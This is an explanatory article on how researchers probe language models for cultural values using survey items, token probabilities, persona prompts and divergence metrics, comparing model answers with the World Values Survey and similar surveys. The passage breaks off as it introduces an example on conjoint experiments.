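# Probing a trained model's cultural preferences with controlled inputs, and what such probes can show

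## What it means to probe a trained model for cultural preferences

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue text a user gives it. People wrote most of that text, so it contains their views on family, authority, religion and money as well as facts and grammar. Researchers in computer science, sociology and psychology therefore examine trained models for traces of those views. They build a probe, which is a set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, and infer from the scores which values and tastes the model learned.

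Some researchers study the models themselves, because a handful of systems now answer questions from people in many countries and it matters whose assumptions shape the answers. Others want to learn about the people who wrote the training text. If a model holds a usable record of those people's attitudes, researchers can query it on a scale that no survey could match. How well a model serves people and how well it records their attitudes can differ, since it may give Nigerian users advice that fits them poorly and still hold an accurate record of Nigerian opinion.

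### From a prompt to a probability

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Their example starts with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws a random number, picks a word in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer answers come from repeating the step, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words:

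P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can use next-word probabilities to measure a model's answers to opinion questions. Jurafsky and Martin use them to classify a sentence as favourable or unfavourable. They put the sentence in a prompt that stops just before the verdict, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The same method works for a survey question. Suppose a prompt asks whether obedience is an especially important quality in a child, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10 (invented figures). A researcher who counts only those two words will record 75 percent for yes. This excludes the remaining 0.60, which went to other openings such as "it" or "that". The choice to exclude it is one reason why different ways of obtaining an answer distribution can disagree.

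The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly guesses the next word of real text, and after each wrong guess an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. The network learns attitudes from text in the same way it learns facts. To use the textbook's example, a network trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors with men.

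Jurafsky and Martin point out that people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of pretraining text. Developers then filter this text, and their filters for toxic language often flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English. So even a probe that perfectly recovered what a model learned in pretraining would describe a filtered collection of documents rather than a population.

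Pretraining alone gives a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this with post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model answers. They first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Then people, or another model, choose the better of two candidate responses, and the model is trained to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. A last stage rewards correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. For questions about values, training on choices between responses probably matters most, because it can make an answer that was common in the pretraining text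 almost disappear from the model's responses. The pretraining text therefore supplies the range of things a model can output about obedience, and post-training strongly influences which of them a user sees first.

A frozen model is one whose training has stopped and whose weights no longer change. A prompt changes the context and the intermediate numbers in the network but not the weights, so the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. A person who hears the same question 5,000 times gets bored, remembers earlier answers and starts to guess at the purpose, but a frozen model starts every new conversation from the same state. Researchers can therefore change one word of the prompt and attribute the change in the probabilities to that word. They can also run a sweep, a series of inputs in which they vary chosen features systematically and hold the others fixed or randomise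 them.

The comparison with an instrument holds only while the model stays the same. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Users can reach a closed model only through a website or a programming interface, and the company that runs it can replace the model or edit the system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever the user types) between one week's measurements and the next. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long and includes a line about caring for people's well-being, so it is not a neutral preface to a question about values.

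Sampling a model more times gives a more precise estimate of its output under one prompt, but it doesn't add any people's views. If obedience appears in 12 percent of 1,000 sampled answers, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), about one percentage point. A survey of 1,000 people chosen at random from a country would have the same standard error if it had the same result, but it would estimate opinion in that country.

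### Three meanings of "preference"

The claim that a model "prefers" independence to obedience in children can refer to any of three things. The first is the model's default answer, which it gives when the prompt names no country, person or period. The second is an attributed distribution, the spread of answers the model gives for a named population. Researchers obtain one by asking about the population directly or by using persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a person with stated attributes. The third is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and output. Researchers often look for such patterns with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations.

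Cultural preferences can differ widely between countries. The World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated in many countries since 1981, asks respondents to pick up to five qualities from a list of those that children might learn at home. The eleven options, given in Visual Capitalist's *Which Values Children Should Be Encouraged to Learn, By Country*, include independence, imagination, religious faith, good manners and obedience. In *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*, the Policy Institute at King's College London found that 3 percent of people in Japan picked obedience in the 2017 to 2022 wave, compared with 12 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in Nigeria.

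Suppose a hypothetical chat model includes obedience in 2 percent of its lists of five when the prompt names no country. When asked what share of Nigerians would pick obedience, it answers 50 percent, and for the British it answers 30 percent. A linear probe on its activations distinguishes passages praising obedient children from passages praising independent ones with 95 percent accuracy.

These readings do not contradict each other. The 2 percent describes how the model answers without instructions, and there is no population against which to check it. It is close to the Japanese figure, but that does not mean the model has Japanese preferences. The 50 and 30 percent are claims about people, so they can be checked against the WVS, which shows that they are eight points too low for Nigeria and eighteen points too high for the United Kingdom. The linear probe's accuracy shows that the network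 carries information that separates the two kinds of passage. It does not show which kind the model would favour, or whether the model uses the information when it answers a question. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs, which is usually called steering, and see whether the answers change.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, a review of the field, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) report that models' default answers often fail to reproduce local and varied cultural associations, but that models respond coherently to prompts and steering aimed at a particular group. A default answer that fits a country badly is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of that country.

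Inferring a model's internal patterns from its outputs is also unreliable. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) examine a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot declined, apologised and gave a reason, as the linguistic theory of politeness predicts a considerate speaker would. Jones and colleagues conclude that the underlying model must contain fairly robust representations of social convention. That is plausible, but a transcript cannot show what form the representations take, or whether the same ones would affect a survey answer.

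### The yardsticks and what they leave out

To score an attributed distribution, researchers need figures on real people, which they have mostly taken from cross-national surveys, most commonly the WVS. PBS's *Which country shares your parenting values?* (2014) reports that the 2010 to 2014 wave covered 82,000 adults in 54 countries and had about 250 questions. The following wave reached around 90 countries. The data files record each person's answers, and the catalogue entry in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists 2,415 valid records for the obedience question in Türkiye in 2018. Researchers can therefore check both how common each answer is and how answers are related, such as whether people who choose obedience also choose religious faith.

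The format of the question affects what a probe measures. Survey respondents choose up to five of eleven qualities, so if everyone chose five at random, each quality would score about 45 percent. The British figure of 12 percent means that few people put obedience in their top five, but most of the other 88 percent may well think it a good quality. Asking a model to rate obedience from 1 to 10 measures something else, so the result should not be compared with the 12 percent.

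Three other instruments condense many answers into a few scales:

- The Inglehart–Welzel map, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places each country at a point on two axes. They derived the axes from WVS answers by factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying scales behind the correlations among many questions. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. The obedience question feeds into the first axis, through an index that sets obedience and religious faith against independence and determination.
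- Geert Hofstede's national dimensions go back to questionnaires that employees of IBM filled in around 1970. The original four are power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, and masculinity, by which Hofstede meant competition and achievement over care and modesty. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later. The scores belong to countries, and Hofstede warned against reading them as descriptions of persons.
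- Shalom Schwartz's circle of values starts from individuals. It arranges ten basic values so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Conformity, which includes obedience, lies across the circle from self-direction. A probe can use this to test the structure of a model's answers as well as their level: simulated respondents who score high on conformity ought to score low on self-direction.

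The standing objection to using these surveys as an answer key is that a country average is not a culture. For example, half the British public chose obedience in 1998, but only 11 percent did in 2022. Among people born before the Second World War, the share fell from 56 percent in 1999 to 24 percent in 2022, still about twice the national figure. A model that outputs 12 percent for "British people" would score full marks against the national average but be badly wrong about the oldest of them. Guilbeault and colleagues class surveys as "thinner" evidence than anthropologists' long immersion in small communities. They also distinguish four levels of culture: the individual outlook, the circle of family and friends, the organisation or movement, and the society or period as a whole, which is the only level that national averages describe.

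The averages are still useful. They come from samples with a known design, and a model that put obedience at 5 percent in Nigeria would be wrong. But matching an average is only a minimal test, and anyone reporting a match should name the year and population the average describes.

### From word embeddings to models of culture

Text appealed to researchers partly because it might avoid this problem. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2018 preprint, journal version 2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans argue that methods based on aggregated survey statistics tend to make a population look uniform, whereas a model trained on one group's texts captures that group's point of view. They used word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that represents each word as a vector, a list of about 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

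They took pairs of opposites such as man and woman, he and she, him and her, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction g in the space that runs from feminine to masculine. The score of any word w is the cosine of the angle between its vector and g:

score(w) = (w · g) / (‖w‖ ‖g‖)

To check the scores, they asked 398 Americans on an online job platform to rate 59 items, from steak to softball, on scales from 0 to 100 for gender, class and race. In an embedding trained on 100 billion words of Google News, the gender scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The correlations for class were weaker, between 0.40 and 0.60 across four embeddings, and those for race ranged from 0.70 for Google News down to 0.17 for a corpus of digitised books. The method worked well only where the association was strong and the corpus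 suited the question. For items of clothing, whose racial associations barely differ, it ranked pairs correctly on race 51.8 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

The study also shows that such a score measures common associations, even when they are historically wrong. Music historians trace the origins of techno to Black musicians in Detroit, yet both the embedding and the survey respondents placed techno towards the white end of the scale.

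Large language models can answer questions such as what children should learn, while the word embeddings they replaced only hold associations. An embedding also assigns each word a single vector, so the choice of corpus determines whose view it represents. To follow changes over time, Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate model for each decade of the twentieth century. In a large language model, the vector for "American" changes with the surrounding text, so whose view one measures depends more on the prompt and less on the corpus. The distinction between a default answer and an attributed distribution arises from this dependence on the prompt.

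The literary scholar Ted Underwood gave a rationale for the newer work in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021), a reply to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" had argued that language models have no access to meaning because no intention to communicate stands behind their words. Underwood answered that historians routinely find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs that never had a single author with a clear purpose. He argued that a language model represents collective practices of this kind, and that it is better to study it as a model of culture than as a failed copy of an individual mind. On this view, researchers who probe a model are asking which practices it represents rather than what it believes. The argument best fits a model that has only been pretrained, since a chat assistant's default answers also reflect what one company wanted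 its product to output.

People who agree that language models are cultural objects still disagree about what kind. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes four positions in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, and two of them affect how to interpret a probe. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her collaborators see a model as a compressed summary of information people have gathered from the world, like a library. Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby hold that a model's output is itself a form of culture, whatever its relation to the world or to human intentions. A mismatch between a model and the WVS is therefore a fault in the summary if Gopnik is right, but on Weatherby's view it may be a finding about a new cultural object.

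Guilbeault and colleagues call the model both a mirror of culture and an engine that acts on it. Their evidence that it mirrors culture comes from patterns in groups. In one study they cite, researchers used GPT-3, trained on text from before the pandemic, to predict the arguments that Republicans and Democrats would later make about vaccine mandates. They grant that models reproduce differences between individuals poorly, because training compresses what many people have in common. They also expect models to reflect some groups better than others. Party allegiance in the United States should be easier to recover than a preference for coffee over tea, because it shapes far more opinions and shows up strongly in text.

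## Survey questions put to models

To give a model a survey, a researcher picks the questions, writes the prompts, turns the model's outputs into a distribution over the answer options, and measures how far that distribution is from the distribution of human answers. Researchers can do each step in different ways, and these differences explain several disagreements between studies.

### Choosing items and writing prompts

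Some survey items make little sense when put to a language model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) left out World Values Survey (WVS) questions about national party systems, local institutions, neighbourhoods and the respondent's own health or happiness, and kept 101 questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) used 39 items from the WVS and all 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire, including one on the respondent's state of health, to which the models mostly answered "good".

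People in different countries also did not answer exactly the same questions. The English version of the WVS asks whether casual sex is justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal marital relationship. A gap between German and Arabic answers to this item, from people or from a model, may partly reflect the wording.

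A survey prompt has to produce an answer that fits the scale. In one study, the prompt tells the model that the user already knows it is an AI without preferences, asks it to reply from a given perspective, such as that of an American, gives the question and the scale, and requests a single number. One variant left out the perspective, as most earlier studies had done. Asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 then answered either 1 (very important) or 4 (not at all important), and explained the 4 by saying that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Because an average of such answers would be meaningless, the study excluded this variant from its analysis of values.

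Refusals are a further problem because a score computed from the remaining items provides little evidence about a model's preferences on the topics it avoids. In that variant, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to only 55 percent of prompts. Across all models and prompts, the questions about national pride and abortion drew the fewest usable answers.

### Three ways to obtain a distribution

A researcher can read the distribution of answers to a survey question from token probabilities, build it from repeated samples, or ask the model to state it, and these methods measure different things.

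Token probabilities describe how the model would begin its reply to one exact prompt. The researcher rescales the probabilities of the option labels so that they sum to 1, as with "yes" and "no" in the obedience example. A single run gives the whole distribution without sampling error. The method assumes that the first token determines the answer, an assumption that often fails for chat models. Studies that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite found that, for some models, the answer implied by the first token differed from the written answer more than half the time. Developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities.

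Repeated sampling counts how often a model's full written answer gives each option. It works on any model, and on questions that ask for a list, such as the WVS question about qualities in children. The result depends on a setting called the temperature, T. Before drawing each word, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low T sharpens the probabilities and a high T flattens them. A 60/40 split stays 60/40 at T = 1 and becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the likelier answer approaches 100%. The measured spread therefore depends partly on the temperature the researchers choose.

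Even at a temperature of 1, a model's replies to the same prompt usually vary little. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran each prompt twelve times, ten of them at that temperature, and on average 87 percent of the replies agreed with the most common one. This measures how consistent a model is under one prompt, and there is no reason to expect it to match how much people disagree. Researchers who want a simulated population therefore vary the age, religion and occupation in the persona prompt from one sample to the next.

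The third method is to ask the model what percentage of a population, such as Nigerians, would choose each option. The model can answer 58 percent even if its output has no randomness. Of the three methods, this one tests most directly whether a model can report how divided a population is, but a model can also score well by having memorised published survey tables.

The same model can give very different results under the three methods. It might report that a country is split 55 to 45 on the death penalty, yet pick the majority answer in 99 of 100 samples when told to answer as a citizen of that country. Those samples would not show that the model lacks information about the split.

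### Scoring the match

A common score for the gap between two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the human distribution, Q the model's, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where D(P ‖ M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no answer in common.

Suppose people split 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and the model splits 90/10. Then M is 70/30, and the two terms are

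D(P ‖ M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126

D(Q ‖ M) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168

Their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.147 bits. Some papers define similarity as one minus the divergence, which gives 0.853. Others subtract its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is about 0.383 here and gives 0.617. The same model answering the same question therefore looks close to people in one paper and only moderately close in the other. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 also changes the scores, because the divergence becomes 0.102. Readers have to check the formula before they compare scores across papers.

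The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets the same worst possible score as one that always answers "strongly disagree". For ordered scales, Wedgwood and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by the distance they would move. On a four-point scale, the model that answers "agree" scores 1/3 and the one that answers "strongly disagree" scores 1. For unordered options they use total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.4 in the 50/50 against 90/10 example.

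Other researchers correlate a model's scores with the survey's across countries. This shows whether the model ranks and spaces countries roughly as the survey does, but not whether its scores are too high or too low overall. A model that scored every country two points too high would still have a correlation of 1.

The human survey answers also date from a particular time, and a model's answers may resemble those from an earlier survey wave more than those from the latest one. A later section discusses this.

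### The first studies

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, worked with three models that fill gaps in sentences and had no post-training: mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. They turned survey questions into statements, such as one saying that time for personal or home life is [blank], and compared the log-probabilities of two opposite words in the gap:

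score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

If "important" had a probability of 0.20 and "unimportant" 0.05 (invented figures), the score would be ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39. The researchers used prompts in 13 languages spoken mostly in one country or region, such as Romanian, Korean and Tagalog, and let the language stand for the country instead of naming it. The scores differed considerably between languages, but their ranking agreed only weakly with the WVS and Hofstede's figures. One weakness of the method is that a language's score may reflect how common its word for "important" is relative to the opposite, rather than what its speakers value.

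In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues put 1,489 questions from Pew, an American polling organisation, to nine models. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, none of the models closely matched the American public, and text-davinci-003, which had been post-trained on human feedback, did worst. The models represented people over 65, the widowed and frequent worshippers least well. Describing a group in the prompt brought the answers only modestly closer to that group's.

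Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to many countries in the same year with GlobalOpinionQA, a question set combining WVS and Pew items. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country, the answers could move towards that country's, but Wedgwood and colleagues note that the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes. Prompts in Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of speakers of these languages.

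Tao and colleagues (2023) popularised the idea of a Western default with *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They put ten World Values Survey questions to five GPT models, in English, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the prompt described an average human being, the answers fell nearest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When it described a person born and living in a particular country, the newer models' answers often moved towards that country's, though some moved away. Tao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on the use of English and the phrasing of the prompts.

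The values a model expresses in a survey depend at least partly on the language used. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that one model could express different values in Chinese and in English. They also found larger differences between small and large versions of Llama 2 than between Llama 2 and Mixtral, a model from another company. A measured default therefore applies only to the model, size and language tested.

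### Named countries against local languages

Researchers can direct a model toward a particular country by writing the prompt in that country's language or by naming the country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared these options on ten models, using 63 survey items, 11 languages and four kinds of prompt. They ran each combination 12 times between November 2024 and April 2025, which gave 332,640 responses. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, a generation that developers have since replaced.

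The main comparison used three kinds of prompt: one in the local language that asked for the perspective of a human, one in the local language that named a nationality, and one in English that named the nationality. The researchers dropped 16 WVS items with little variation, including the eleven about qualities in children. For each remaining question, they correlated the models' answers with the survey figures across the 11 countries.

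| Prompt | Correlation on 23 WVS items | Correlation on Hofstede's six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, human perspective | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language alone changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes bore little relation to how the countries differ. Adding the local language to a named nationality weakened the correlation between the changes in answers and the differences between countries. A user who writes in Hindi will thus get somewhat different answers about values from one who writes in English, but the answers won't reliably be closer to those of people in India.

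The researchers also treated the models' answers to the 23 WVS items for each country as one profile and compared it with the answers of real populations. Averaged across all the English prompts that named a nationality, the models' profiles correlated most strongly with those of Americans (0.73), Germans (0.71), the Dutch (0.65) and the Japanese (0.60). Brazil came next at 0.39, and India was last at 0.11. When the prompt asked for an Indian person's perspective, the profile correlated at 0.72 with Americans and at 0.20 with Indians. Prompts for an Arab person's perspective moved the answers furthest from those of the top four countries, but the answers resembled those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) more than those of Egyptians (0.48), the Arab population in the comparison.

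Germans, Americans and the Dutch give similar answers to these questions, and the Japanese are not far from them, so a model that resembles one of these populations will resemble the others too. The data show a pull towards one shared profile, and Japan's place among the four is not evidence that the models learned Japanese culture well. With only 11 countries, the data also cannot show whether Swedes or Uruguayans would come closer still.

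The amount of training text in each language probably explains some but not all of the pull. Meta tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers fit the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil. Models from Chinese and French companies showed the same pattern as the American ones.

### Answering as a person or predicting one

Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether it matters how a prompt indicates a country. They put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 13 combinations of language and country. In one prompt, they gave only the question in the local language. In another, they added that the user comes from the country. In a persona prompt, they asked the model to answer as a person from there, and in a third-person prompt, they asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

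The distance between the model's answer and the survey distribution was measured twice, once with the plain English question and once with the prompt under test. Subtracting the second distance from the first shows how far the prompt moved the answer towards the survey distribution. A negative value means the prompt moved the answer away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Third person |
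|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone made almost no difference on these newer models either. Prediction worked best for three of the four. It beat the persona prompt in all 13 combinations of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. The gains were mostly on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained hard to match. Gemini's top score covers only 79 percent of the questions because it hedged or refused on the rest, while GPT-5.4 answered 97 percent.

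The improvements are modest. The third-person prompt cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the survey by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The same prompt changed Claude's answers by 0.209 on that scale but brought them only 0.019 closer to the survey.

Part of the remaining distance comes from the scoring. The test has 21,008 responses, exactly one for each combination of 101 questions, 13 language-country pairs and 16 model-prompt pairs, so it compares a single model answer with a distribution of human answers. If people split 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from that distribution. The figures can be used to compare prompts, but they cannot show how well a model captures the spread of opinion in a country.

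### How far the Western default holds

Evidence that models default to answers close to those of the United States and Western Europe spans several years, questionnaires and developers, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one study design. But Kharchenko and colleagues, in a study that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review, found that all five of their models favoured long-term orientation, the Hofstede dimension on which East Asian countries score high and the United States low. Whether a model appears Western therefore depends on which values a researcher asks about.

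A newer study shows that the default may not describe actual Americans very well either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covers how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, are in 10 situations, which makes 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. They also asked each model for ratings without naming a society, and compared these with the model's own estimates for the 90 societies. The estimate for the United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth.

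When 90 societies were ranked by how close their real survey ratings were to the models' default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default answers were closer to the models' estimates of American norms than to Americans' real ratings.

So the claim is well supported in a limited form: when a prompt names no country, current models tend to answer as they would for the United States or a similar country. It doesn't follow that this is all they have learned. GPT-5.4's answers came a fifth closer to the surveys when Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a prediction, with no change to the weights, and a study that used only persona prompts would have missed more than half of that gain. On the other side, the 2024 models kept much of their American and German profile even when the prompt named India. An explicit country name weakens the default without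 removing it, and how much it does so depends on the model and the phrasing. (Smaller changes, such as the order of the options, also matter, as a later section shows.)

### Differences between societies

Even when a model changes its answers in the right direction, it may not change them enough. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. The ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49 for the four models, so the models made societies look less than half as different as the surveys did. The models also often ranked the societies in the wrong order. The correlation between estimated and surveyed averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33 for the typical scenario. It was higher for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences over conduct that some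 find vulgar.

The researchers first found the understatement in GPT-5 and registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models, which makes a chance result unlikely. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so avoidance of extreme numbers alone does not explain the understatement. Prompts in local languages raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test on 16 societies. But the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the difference between those two countries in English or in Arabic.

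Rigouts Terryn and Bulté got a milder result when they measured variation across countries. They divided the standard deviation across countries by the mean for each WVS item, then averaged the results. The average was 0.21 for people and 0.18 for models prompted in English with a named nationality. The choice of items probably explains part of the contrast, since people write far more about how countries differ over religion and sex than about where it is rude to read a newspaper. On homosexuality, though, the figure was 0.59 for people and 0.29 for the models. Persona prompts can also produce variation through caricature. Llama began several replies with "Comrade" when asked to answer as a Russian, and Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

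### Differences within a society

A country's average leaves out how much its people disagree. Suppose half the people in one town answer 5 on a ten-point scale and half answer 6, while in another town half answer 1 and half answer 10. Both towns average 5.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second. A model that answers 5 and 6 equally often matches both averages, but it matches the distribution of answers only in the first town.

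Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested this using data from the 2,012 Singaporeans in the latest WVS wave. ("Silicon sampling" means using a model in place of survey respondents.) They described each person to GPT-5.4 by 14 attributes, including age, religion, ethnicity, education and job. They generated 30 simulated respondents from each description, at a temperature of 1, and asked them 27 questions about immigration and ethics, once with the questions split over several prompts and once with all of them in a single prompt.

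The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, which the researchers call moderately faithful. The spread of answers was much less accurate. Its standard deviation averaged 24 percent of the human figure with split prompts and 23 percent with a single prompt, and it was smaller than the human figure on every question. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a question at 24 percent keeps only about 6 percent of the human variance.

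Simulated respondents can match a population's average answer without matching the spread of its answers. Asked about euthanasia on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Singaporeans averaged 4.06, and the simulated respondents in the single-prompt version averaged 4.10. But the standard deviation was 3.17 for the real answers and 1.05 for the simulated ones, so the simulated answers clustered around mild doubt although the public was divided. On theft, bribery and five other ethical questions, every simulated respondent answered 1, while some real people chose higher numbers.

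One possible explanation is that the model gives each persona the typical answer for people like that. The variance of people's answers Y splits into two parts, given their attributes X:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Survey answers vary both between the averages of different groups, such as young Buddhists and elderly Muslims, and among people who share the same attributes. A simulation that gave every persona its exact group average would reproduce the first kind of variation and lose the second. If the 14 attributes explained 6 percent of the variance in an answer, this simulation would keep √0.06, or about 24 percent, of the standard deviation. Lam and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of variation, so the agreement with their figure may be a coincidence.

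Lam and colleagues' results for homosexuality fit the idea, however. With split prompts, the simulated answers to this question kept 70 percent of the human standard deviation, more than on any other question. They suggest that the model recognises homosexuality as the moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided. Alternatively, age and religion may predict people's answers to this question unusually well, so that typical answers alone already differ a lot between personas. Comparing only people who share all the listed attributes could distinguish the two explanations, because only a model that had learned the disagreement itself would give such people different answers.

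## Experiments with scenarios whose details are varied

A survey question about obedience names the value without describing a situation, but people who use chat models often describe a situation and ask what to do. Several details of the situation may affect the advice at once. To measure each detail's effect, researchers write a scenario with gaps, have a program fill them at random, and compare the answers. Social scientists call this a factorial experiment, or a conjoint experiment when respondents judge whole descriptions with many features.

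### How random combination isolates a feature

Each gap in the scenario is a factor, and the values that can fill it are its levels. A scenario about a job offer might have one factor for the pay rise, with levels of 10 and 50 percent, and another for whether the user's parents object. Eight factors with three levels each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 scenarios, but a researcher can learn a lot from 1,000 of them. If the program draws the level of each factor independently, each level appears in about 333 scenarios, with roughly the same mix of levels for the other factors. Pay rises are then similar in scenarios with and without an objection, so pay cannot explain a difference between the answers.

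In many conjoint experiments, respondents see two descriptions, or profiles, and choose one. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give the example of two political candidates described by party, gender, education and region. They say a difference between averages counts as the effect of a feature only if the researcher assigns the feature levels at random, earlier scenarios do not influence later answers (no carry-over), and it does not matter which profile comes first (no order effect).

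A frozen model can meet the condition on carry-over better than any person if each scenario opens a new conversation. Order effects are harder to avoid, because models often favour an option because of its position. Researchers randomise the order or show every pair in both orders. This stops the position bias from favouring any feature, but the bias can still hide preferences. A model that always picked the first profile would show no effect of any feature, just like a model that was indifferent to all of them.

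Extra answers from a model cost little, so researchers may be tempted to keep sampling until an effect becomes significant. Doing so invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals. Molitor and colleagues construct p-values and confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, and in common conjoint settings these often save more than a quarter of the planned sample.

### The average marginal component effect

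Let a be a level of the feature under study, b a combination of levels of all the other features, and r(b) the share of scenarios that contain this combination. The marginal mean of a is the average chance of a given answer, such as "go", when the feature has level a:

M(a) = Σ P(go | a, b) × r(b)

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference between two marginal means:

AMCE(a₁, a₀) = M(a₁) − M(a₀) = Σ [P(go | a₁, b) − P(go | a₀, b)] × r(b)

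Under independent random assignment, a researcher can estimate it by subtracting one average from another.

Suppose a model advises users on whether to take a job abroad. The table gives invented probabilities that it says "go".

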